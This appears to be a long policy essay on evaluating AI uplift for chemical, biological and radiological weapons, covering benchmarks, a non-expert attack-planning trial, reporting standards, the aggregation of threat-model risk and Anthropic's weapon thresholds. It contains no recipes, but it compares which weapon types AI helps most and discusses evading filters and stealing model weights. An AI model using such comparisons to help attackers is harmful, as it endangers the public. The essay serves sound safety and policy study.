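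A test's format can also hide real differences between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when OpenAI tested o1 and the newer o3 on virology problems with one correct option each, both scored 59%. When the test's designers later used a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If the choice of format can hide progress within virology, multiple-choice scores are even less reliable for comparing virology with chemistry.

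Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails an easy test of knowledge probably can't do the harder work that depends on that knowledge. But leading models stopped failing such tests some time ago. Reed and colleagues compared Google's 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with human results, and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

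Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows the limits of such tests. The lab evaluated 18 models from several countries against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. For biology, it tested hazardous knowledge and whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures. For chemistry, it tested hazardous knowledge and refusals but had no practical test. The lab found that no model had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk. It thought a firmer answer would require more detailed threat models and deeper testing. Those models are now out of date, but it is still difficult to reach a firm answer from such tests.

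### A trial that covered all four kinds of weapon

The best direct comparison comes from the July 2026 trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or at Nemesys Insights. They tested an unreleased model with more than 500 non-experts, who wrote attack plans on paper and carried out none of them. Their threshold exceedance framework fixes in advance what would count as dangerous uplift. It works in six steps:

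1. Define a non-expert. For the chemical part, this meant someone who had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it.
2. Fix the scope of the attack. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 aimed to cause at least 100 casualties.
3. Divide the participants into three groups. One writes a plan with only the internet, another writes one with AI, and a third writes one with the internet and revises it in a second session with AI.
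4. Have experts score each plan's accuracy, completeness and chances of success, without telling them who used AI.
5. Check for "material uplift". AI must improve the same score both for new plans and for revised ones, by at least a tenth of the scale each time, and both improvements must be statistically significant.
6. Check three further conditions: whether enough plans reflect expert-level instruction, whether the model gave technical instructions at all, and whether the judged chances of success exceed rates from past plots.

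A model counts as providing uplift only if it meets every condition. This rule makes false alarms less likely but could miss a model that greatly helps people write new plans and helps little with revising existing ones. The test for revised plans is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement in the second session may have come from having more time. The check for technical instructions was too easy to be useful, because it looked for keywords and at least 96% of the plans passed in every part of the trial.

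| | Plans made with AI | Rated expert-level | Judged chance of delivering the weapon | Judged chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

A company that had run only the biological part would have guessed correctly that the model provided no material uplift for chemical weapons. But it would have greatly underestimated the model's chemical guidance, which experts rated as expert-level more than three times as often as its biological guidance. It would also have missed radiological weapons, the one area where the model did provide material uplift. After finding this uplift, Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters to address it, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded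 the thresholds.

The gap between 69% and 19% may partly reflect the judges. About a dozen technical specialists rated the chemical plans and a different dozen or so rated the biological ones, and the chemists may have been more generous. The two scenarios may also have differed in difficulty. But the gap is large, and it fits Danzig's view that chemistry is more like following a recipe.

Expert-level guidance produced no material uplift, possibly because good chemical information was already easy to find online, so people without AI also wrote decent plans. AI improved the operational side of revised chemical plans, almost enough to meet the threshold, but made no detectable difference to their science.

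The comparison with past plots is harder to interpret because many past plotters had smaller aims, while everyone in the trial had instructions to aim for at least 100 casualties. The judges' 11% for each outcome is far below the share of past chemical plots that led to use (55%) and well above the share that caused at least 100 casualties (about 3%).

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 weakly support the same conclusion as the expert ratings. Specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert's help). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, a rating of 3, but the third gave it a 0. Three chemists who disagreed that much are too few to show much about the model's chemistry, so it would be worth asking more.

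### What model reports publish

AI companies usually publish a report with each major model, often called a system card or model card. The table counts the chemical and biological benchmarks in four of these reports. The figures for 2025 come from Reed and colleagues and cover three models that are no longer current.

| Model | Report published | Benchmarks | Benchmarks with a chemistry part |
|---|---|---|---|
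| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 3 | 1 (WMDP) |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 5 | 0 |

Anthropic's five benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 cover virology, DNA design, RNA design and the protein shells of viruses. But its threshold for known weapons covers "chemical and/or biological weapons", so biological benchmarks contribute to a decision about both. Relying on biological tests is safer here than it would be for ruling out chemical risk, because Anthropic already treats the model as having crossed that threshold. For such a model, it is more important to know whether the safeguards work for chemistry.

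Reed and colleagues counted only benchmarks, leaving out expert exercises and human trials, so a company with a zero in the last column may still have tested chemistry. Anthropic tests it mainly by asking chemists to work with its models. That can reveal more than a multiple-choice test, but it is harder to repeat for every new model or compare between companies. The Mythos 5.1 report includes an organic chemistry benchmark, but as a measure of scientific usefulness. Anthropic could use the same kind of automated test to track whether its models are improving faster in chemistry than in biology.

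Outside testing can also focus on biology. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for biosecurity risks before their release. Testing for chemical weapons risks would need evaluators with different expertise.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company skipped a chemical test or withheld the result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) contains examples of both problems. One developer reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers but gave no details or scores, so outsiders could not judge how good its chemical tests were. Another used a risk category that covered both biology and chemistry, but the document lists only biological tests, which probably stood in for chemical ones. A third developer published WMDP scores and also had experts assess biological, radiological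 and nuclear risks, with no mention of chemical ones.

### The STREAM reporting standard

A common reporting standard could make such gaps visible. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up with advice from 23 experts. Righetti helped to write both the standard and the review that applied it to the 2025 reports. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which follow a test from its purpose to its interpretation:

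1. **Relevance:** which ability the test measures, which threat model it informs, and what result would show that the model has or lacks that ability
2. **Construction:** the number and type of questions, and how people or software marked the answers
3. **Conditions:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and what testers did to get its best performance
4. **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
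5. **Comparison:** how humans did on the same test, or why no human comparison makes sense
6. **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed

A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, because readers should find all the evidence in one place.

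Reed and colleagues compared the 2025 reports against 23 criteria, and none did very well. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many for any one test. For their best-documented tests, Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. No report included an example question or explained what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

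STREAM rates how clearly a company describes its tests, so a company could get full marks without testing chemistry at all. But the relevance criteria require the company to name the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability in question, and, for full marks, to explain any major limits on the test's relevance. If it used a virology score as evidence about nerve agents, these details would make that easier for readers to notice and object to.

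### Why some results stay secret

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. The answer key to a realistic test of weapons knowledge could serve as a set of instructions, and an attacker could use even a table of scores to choose which model to try for each part of the work. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance on biological tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information by how widely companies should share it. Under this guidance, companies can publish their main findings and their scores on public benchmarks, but should keep fully specified threat models and detailed methods within trusted networks, and specific weaknesses of a model private. Anthropic similarly published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026).

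The legal limits on chemical weapons experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe help explain the lack of laboratory trials, in which people would have to make something. They explain the lack of written tests less well, since several chemical benchmarks are already public.

Secrecy also does not explain why companies publish so much more about biology than about chemistry, since biological details can be at least as dangerous. Companies already publish virology scores without publishing hazardous questions, and they could do the same for chemistry. Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The public would then know, without seeing the questions, that the company had tested chemistry and that an outside body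 had checked how it did so.

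## Why one threat model understates the total, and by how much

The value of separate tests for chemical weapons and for help to funded groups depends partly on how much danger the lone-wolf epidemic threat model leaves out. Adding the threats together is simple, but it requires a complete list of threats that don't overlap, which analysts rarely have.

### Adding up the threats

Suppose analysts have n threat models. For each one they estimate p, the chance that the event happens in a given year, and d, the average number of deaths if it does. Then:

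total expected deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

This sum is correct whether or not the events affect one another, as long as no event appears in two models. The chance of at least one event takes a different calculation. If the events are independent, it is one minus the chance that none of them happens:

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Leaving out a threat can only lower the estimated total, because no threat can cause fewer than zero deaths. An estimate for a single threat model is therefore a minimum for the total, if the estimate is correct.

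The table adds two invented threats to the figures from Righetti's main AI scenario. The assumed average death toll is 2.5 million for an epidemic started by a funded group and 500 for a chemical attack.

| Threat model | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lone-wolf epidemic (Righetti) | 1.05% | 14,000 |
| Funded-group epidemic (invented) | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| Chemical attack (invented) | 5% | 25 |
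| All three (partly invented) | About 6.2% | 19,025 |

Adding funded groups and chemical attacks to lone-wolf epidemics raises expected deaths by 36% and makes at least one event in a given year almost six times as likely. Funded groups account for nearly all the additional deaths, and chemical attacks account for nearly all the increase in the chance of an event. Over ten years, the chance of at least one event would be about 10% for lone-wolf epidemics alone and 47% for all three threats.

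The gap in expected deaths could be much larger under other assumptions. Funded groups alone would double Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year if their yearly chance of causing an epidemic were 0.56% instead of 0.2%. Large anthrax attacks would also double it at a yearly chance of about 11%, using the Office of Technology Assessment's lowest death toll. Chemical attacks that killed 500 people each would have to happen 28 times a year to have the same effect. Anyone who thinks the lone-wolf model misses most of the expected deaths therefore needs an argument about organisations with epidemic or anthrax weapons.

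### Deaths or events

Risks with the same expected deaths can differ in ways that matter. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths and the certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. They prefer a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of harm. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

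The curve shows why the two measures in the table differ so much. If each event kills exactly its average number, the yearly chance of an event with at least 100 deaths is 1.05% from lone-wolf epidemics and 6.2% from all three threats. For at least 100,000 deaths, the figures are 1.05% and 1.25%. A city that planned its emergency services using the lone-wolf model alone would therefore greatly underestimate the risk. The error would be much smaller for someone who cares only about the very largest disasters.

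Kaplan and Garrick add that one curve isn't enough either, because analysts are unsure which curve is right. In the table, that uncertainty matters more than the missing threats. If Righetti's lowest estimate, 1,200 deaths a year, were correct, all three threats together would cause 6,225 expected deaths, and the published median of 14,000 for one threat would be more than twice the true total. Replacing that median with an average of nearly 60,000 would reduce the two invented threats' share of the total from 26% to 8%.

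Even a wide range may be too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Between 20% and 50% of the right answers fell outside those ranges.

The totals also include deaths that would be expected without AI, such as about 2,000 of Righetti's 14,000. If AI raised the funded groups' yearly chance from 0.15% to 0.2% and the chance of a chemical attack from 4% to 5%, it would add 1,255 expected deaths through those two threats, compared with 12,000 through lone attackers. Studying only lone attackers would then understate AI's effect by less than a tenth, though it would understate the total by about a quarter.

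### Counting the same attack twice

Adding threats together can also make the total too high. Kaplan and Garrick say that categories of scenario should be mutually exclusive, but estimates from different sources can easily overlap. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts cover every kind of human-caused epidemic, so adding them to Righetti's estimate would count lone attackers twice.

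Some attackers also fit two categories. A government scientist who steals a pathogen and releases it alone could count under state programmes or lone attackers. Righetti's definition classifies attacks by who directs them, so a scientist acting on nobody's orders is a lone attacker. Other rules would work too, as long as analysts apply the same one to every row.

If two categories overlap, the chance that at least one event happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance of both. Analysts rarely have a good estimate of the chance of both, so redrawing the categories to remove the overlap is usually easier.

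### When attackers change weapons

Threats also affect each other because attackers choose among weapons. In an invented example, ten people a year try to make a virus, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an epidemic that kills 1.4 million. That gives 14,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of at least one epidemic. A new safeguard then prevents all ten from making a virus, and five of them switch to chemical weapons, each with a 10% chance of killing 50 people. Expected deaths fall from 14,000 to 25 a year, but the yearly chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 1% to 41%.

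Switching from chemical weapons to viruses would kill far more people. In this example, each chemical attacker causes five expected deaths and each virus attacker 1,400. A safeguard that stopped only chemical attacks would do more harm than good if more than one in 280 of the people it stopped went on to try viruses. Few people who fail at a chemical weapon are likely to attempt something harder, and the abandoned plots Binder describes suggest that many would go back to bombs or guns. A company that protects against both weapons at once has less need to estimate how many attackers would switch.

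A bioterrorism risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006 had this problem. It treated terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, as events with fixed probabilities. In 2008 a National Academies committee objected, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, that terrorists are intelligent opponents who adapt to defences. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, an attacker may pick another, and the assessment would overstate how much the vaccine reduces the risk.

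Brown and Cox took the criticism further in 2011, arguing that even well-trained, unbiased experts can misjudge the probabilities because attackers may know things about their own options that defenders don't. Barry Ezell and colleagues were more sympathetic to the government's approach, and replied to the committee in 2010 that the subject was too new for any single method to be enough.

Righetti cites this dispute and draws from the literature the practical advice to keep the model simple, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and consult a representative range of experts. Righetti's model doesn't include attackers switching between weapons, so it can't show how much of a virology safeguard's benefit would remain if they did.

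### One AI release, several risks

A capable AI model released without good safeguards could help lone attackers, funded groups and chemists at the same time, so the events in the table are not really independent. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single fault disables several systems meant to be separate. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart.

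Suppose the three chances in the table share a cause. In half of all years, attackers can use a powerful model without safeguards, and all three chances double. In the other half, the chances are zero. Expected deaths still average 19,025 a year, and the chance of at least one event falls only from 6.2% to 6.1%. But the chance of two or more events in the same year doubles, from about 0.06% to 0.13%. That is still small, though it would matter to hospitals and investigators who had planned for one crisis at a time.

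When threats share a cause, one effective safeguard can reduce several risks, but estimates of those risks are also less reliable. If analysts overrate AI's ability to teach practical skills, they will overrate every threat on the list, and adding more threats won't cancel out the error.

### Passing every test and failing the total

If a company checks each threat separately, it can accept a total risk above its own limit. Suppose it adds safeguards if expected deaths exceed 15,000 a year. The three threats in the table have expected yearly deaths of 14,000, 5,000 and 25, so none triggers safeguards, even though the total is 19,025. The same problem arises with a 6% limit on the yearly chance of an attack, because the separate chances are 1.05%, 0.2% and 5%, but the combined chance is 6.2%.

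Dividing threats more finely makes the understatement worse. Righetti's lone-wolf estimate of roughly 14,000 expected deaths exceeds a limit of 10,000. If the estimate is split by attackers' education, in proportion to how many attacks each group makes, biology PhDs account for roughly 2,800 deaths, science graduates for 8,400 and everyone else for 2,800. Each group is then below the limit, although the total danger hasn't changed.

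One solution is to set a limit for the total risk as well as for each threat, but the total is hard to estimate. Companies mostly measure models' abilities, and a virology score can't be added to a chemistry score. Someone would first have to convert both into a common unit such as expected deaths, using estimates as uncertain as Righetti's. A simpler solution is to lower the separate limits whenever a model comes close to several of them at once. This would sometimes trigger safeguards unnecessarily, but it wouldn't depend on an uncertain estimate of the total.

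Adding up the risks from different companies' models can also overstate the total. If five companies each release a model that can give an attacker the same help, the attacker needs only one of them. The fifth release adds much less risk than the first, unless its safeguards are weaker.

### Why analysts leave threats out

All of this assumes the important threats are on the list. Kaplan and Garrick define a risk analysis as a list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. When they developed the idea, critics of a large US study of nuclear reactor accidents were objecting that any such list must be incomplete, and that the danger lay in whatever the analysts hadn't thought of.

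Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but reject the conclusion that reactors should not be built, since every alternative also has unlisted risks. They add a category called "other" for every scenario that nobody has listed, and estimate its probability as they would for a listed scenario. The estimate can always start from at least one piece of evidence, the fact that none of those scenarios has happened yet.

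For AI, the historical record is very weak evidence because it covers only about four years, starting with ChatGPT's release in late 2022. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a given kind of event are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 53%. The estimate in the "other" row of a table of AI threats must therefore rest almost entirely on judgement.

People tend to make that row too small. In experiments published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. Six branches covered specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

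Some students saw a diagram with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The table compares the share they gave that branch with the share implied by answers to the full diagram.

| Who saw a shortened diagram | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full diagram |
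|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The comparison groups, who saw the full diagram, were 93 students and 13 mechanics. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Although the mechanics overlooked causes they dealt with at work, they did slightly better than the students. They gave "all other problems" about half of what they should have, compared with less than a third for students who saw the same diagram.

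A second experiment, closer to the problem with threat models, repeated the first result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought starting failures were less likely overall. They had moved some of the missing causes to the branches they could see and forgotten others.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and concluded that the main one was availability, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ambiguity also contributed. Someone who doesn't see an ignition branch may reasonably put ignition faults under the battery, which is more a disagreement about labels than a failure to think of those faults.

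Readers of an analysis that covers only lone attackers are in a similar position to the students. Righetti's caveat that the estimate may be a lower bound amounts to an "other" branch without a number. The experiments suggest that many readers will underestimate that branch, but they can't show by how much, because people know far more about why cars don't start than about who might build a weapon.

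Incentives can also keep a list short. In his 2018 speech *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick still called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He thought analysts knew how to be more thorough but often weren't, because regulations didn't require it and decision makers were satisfied with compliance. He was talking mostly about nuclear power, which has analysed its risks this way for decades, and AI developers have had much less practice at it.

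### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to lengthen the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Total risk is the sum of the risks from all three groups. Analysts who look only at the first group make the mistake the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse than the past can happen.

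Their procedure uses two separate teams. One writes a detailed story about a possible catastrophe, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers add the result to a running total, publish it, and begin again with a new story. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific hypothetical attack. A detailed story can also show a point where someone could have prevented the disaster.

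Carpenter and colleagues then calculate what an analyst loses by skipping this work. Suppose the analyst would have noticed each imagined threat anyway with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate falls short by:

shortfall = sum over imagined threats of (1 − π) × yearly rate × average loss

If someone who studies only lone attackers has a 20% chance of noticing each of the two invented threats in the earlier table, they will underestimate the total by an average of 80% of 5,025, or 4,020 expected deaths a year. The paper also shows that they will underestimate how much losses vary. If people who don't speculate about threats gradually get better at noticing them, speculating is most useful early on.

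The formula measures the value of speculation by comparing the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate rather than with the truth, and the model assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimate most imagined disasters, someone who ignored those disasters could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but their proof doesn't establish that, and they have no trial of the procedure to support it.

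Publishing every story would also be unwise when the subject is weapons. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could learn from the exercise. For chemical and biological attacks, the organisers could publish the estimates and keep the stories private.

### The case against long lists

Work by the same psychologists also supports critics of long lists. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, because it becomes easier to imagine. Their example is scientists who raised remote dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity.

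*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) also reports experiments in which people judged a branch of a fault tree more important when it was presented as two smaller ones. An analyst who splits "chemical attack" into five kinds may therefore get a higher total without learning anything new.

Support theory, published by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, explains this pattern. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the corresponding figures were 32% and 53%.

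The true figures were about 92% for natural deaths and 8% for unnatural ones. Going into detail therefore moved the students' estimates closer to the truth for natural deaths and further from it for unnatural ones. A higher total from a longer list could be a correction or an exaggeration, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

Very small probabilities are easy to exaggerate. Suppose analysts add twenty far-fetched scenarios, each of which would kill a million people, and give each a yearly chance of 0.1% because smaller numbers feel like false precision. Those scenarios add 20,000 expected deaths a year, more than everything in the earlier table. If the true chances were a thousand times lower, the scenarios would add 20 expected deaths a year.

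One check is to estimate the total first, such as the yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic, and then see whether the estimates for the separate threats add up to something close. A large gap means at least one of the estimates is wrong. Carpenter and colleagues rely on separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters, who can judge a frightening scenario to be very unlikely. This is sensible, but it works only if the underwriters are more sceptical about larger disasters, which the paper assumes. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

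The other complaint is that a long list scatters effort. If a company divided its testing budget equally among the three threats in the table, chemical attacks would get a third of the money but account for about 0.1% of the expected deaths. Carpenter and colleagues would stop adding scenarios when the cost of the next one exceeds its benefits, which include better estimates and new ideas for prevention. This is a reason to prefer a few broad threat models to dozens of narrow ones.

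But dividing effort in proportion to expected deaths would also be a mistake, because what matters is how much the next dollar can achieve. Suppose another $1 million would reduce the risk of lone-wolf epidemics by 1%, since companies have already done the easy work, but would cut the risk from funded groups by 5% and from chemical attacks by 80%. It would prevent 140 expected deaths a year if spent on lone attackers, 250 on funded groups and 20 on chemical attacks. Funded groups would then deserve the money, although lone attackers cause nearly three times as many expected deaths. Someone who cared most about the chance of any attack would spend it on chemical weapons. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

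## Which weapons and attackers company rules and laws cover

AI companies choose which weapons and attackers to cover when they write their safety policies. A policy usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Each threshold is based on a threat model, which affects what the company tests, which requests it blocks and which thieves it tries to keep out. Anthropic has published every version of its policy, so outsiders can trace how its thresholds for weapons have changed.

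### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) for AI that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. The policy already had one for AI that could help people with basic technical training make them.

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leaving two thresholds for weapons. The known-weapons threshold, which has not changed since, covers AI that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The novel-weapons threshold replaced the one for state programmes, and Anthropic reworded it three months later.

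| In force from | Who gets the help | How much help | Weapons | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift | CBRN | None stated |
| February 2026 | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Significant help | Novel chemical and biological | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace scarce specialists | Novel chemical and biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

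In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the novel-weapons threshold, but the company said the same month that it could not rule out help to state programmes. The two statements are compatible because the threshold now includes a scale of harm, and a model could help a state make weapons that are much less destructive than a pandemic.

The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more, while radiological and nuclear work is limited by access to materials. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. In Amazon's trial of attack planning, radiological weapons were the only kind for which AI gave significant help. The participants only wrote plans and did not have to obtain materials, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's reasoning. But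 a company that stops testing for a type of weapon would not notice if that reasoning stopped being true.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. It mainly changed the threshold for automated AI research and the rules for risk reports, and it left both weapons thresholds unchanged. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026.

### What the novel-weapons threshold requires

The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets several conditions, some of them in footnotes:

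- The team has, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities.
- With the model, it could do everything from designing the weapon to using it.
- Without the model, it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people. "Without" means a world with only the best AI of 2023.
- The weapon is novel, and could cause an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

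A team like this roughly matches Righetti's "somewhat capable group", so the threshold extends well beyond lone attackers. But it fits large state programmes less well, because a government that already employs the specialists doesn't need a substitute for them. A model that halved the time such a programme took would not necessarily cross the threshold, although the March 2025 wording could have covered that kind of help.

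Anthropic considers such a catastrophe unlikely. In August 2026, it estimated that each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, that an attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and that a successful programme has a 5–20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, deliberately or by accident, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. Anthropic's overall range is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to ten such attackers.

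At the top of that range, the yearly chance is 0.2%. If the event killed about 15 million people, as COVID-19 did, that would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, about twice Righetti's figure for lone attackers with AI. The bottom of the range would mean 75 expected deaths a year. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a large country would make an attempt if it expected to succeed. The range is too wide to tell whether funded teams pose more risk than lone attackers, but it doesn't justify leaving funded teams out.

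### Whether a chemical weapon could qualify

Although the threshold names chemical weapons, in practice it is about contagious weapons, because no published casualty estimate for a chemical weapon comes close to the scale of COVID-19. The highest estimate for a single chemical attack is about 125,000 deaths. Reaching the COVID-19 figure of 15 million would take 120 such attacks, or 3,000 as deadly as Halabja. Even the highest estimate for anthrax, which is not contagious, is 3 million deaths, a fifth of the COVID-19 figure.

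There are two possible exceptions. "Consequences" could include more than deaths, so a chemical attack that started a major war might qualify. A new chemical far more poisonous than any existing one might also qualify, but an attacker would still have to make enough of it and expose millions of people to it, and greater toxicity solves only part of that problem.

In its February risk report, Anthropic explained that it ranks chemical weapons lower because it expects that attackers would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. That is a good argument about terrorists in a country at peace, but it is much weaker for governments. Assad's forces carried out 217 chemical attacks over twelve years, and detection did not stop them.

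The known-weapons threshold suits chemical attacks better because it has no fixed casualty figure. It is still demanding if read strictly, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no past chemical attack has had such effects.

A funded group that wants an established nerve agent therefore falls outside both thresholds, because its members may have more than a basic technical background and its weapon is not novel. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presumes that AI would change little for well-resourced attackers because they can already make known weapons. He disagrees because he thinks making a task much easier still matters. The expert estimates that Righetti cites also suggest that such groups have plenty of room to improve.

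This gap is smaller in practice than in the written rules. A filter can't distinguish a student's question from a professional chemist's, so protections meant for novices also block some requests from funded groups. The gap is in how strong those protections have to be.

### Anthropic's account of the rewording

Anthropic said it made the May 2026 change "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company calls the change a clarification of what the threshold had always meant. It adds that its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

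That is right about the level of help, since a model that can't significantly help a team can't replace its specialists either. But a model could help a team significantly without replacing its specialists, and Anthropic's newer models may be an example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. That uplift might have met the threshold as worded in February.

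It might also not have counted, because the February wording required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The change made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another, so it was neither purely a loosening nor purely a clarification.

Mowshowitz accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. AI could also speed up a team's work or let it test more ideas. He expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would require much stronger reasons for changing the rules while a decision is pending, because such commitments are meant to settle the response in advance. The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card that relied on it.

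Outsiders have little evidence for checking Anthropic's conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this model probably does not meet the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version to check for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but the review criticises it for not disclosing any similar check for chemical and biological weapons. A second opinion would be especially useful here because whether AI can replace a world-leading specialist is largely a matter of expert judgement.

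### How the threat model affects security

Focusing on novices has its clearest practical effect on protection against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the company's filters. In May 2025 Anthropic said its security standard did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the novice threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a general way around the filters than through theft.

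That reasoning makes sense for novices, because a government that steals a model is unlikely to hand it out to thousands of amateurs, but it fails for a state programme, which needs only one theft. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level SL4, the fourth of five, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to do this alone, but it does commit to applying protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use.

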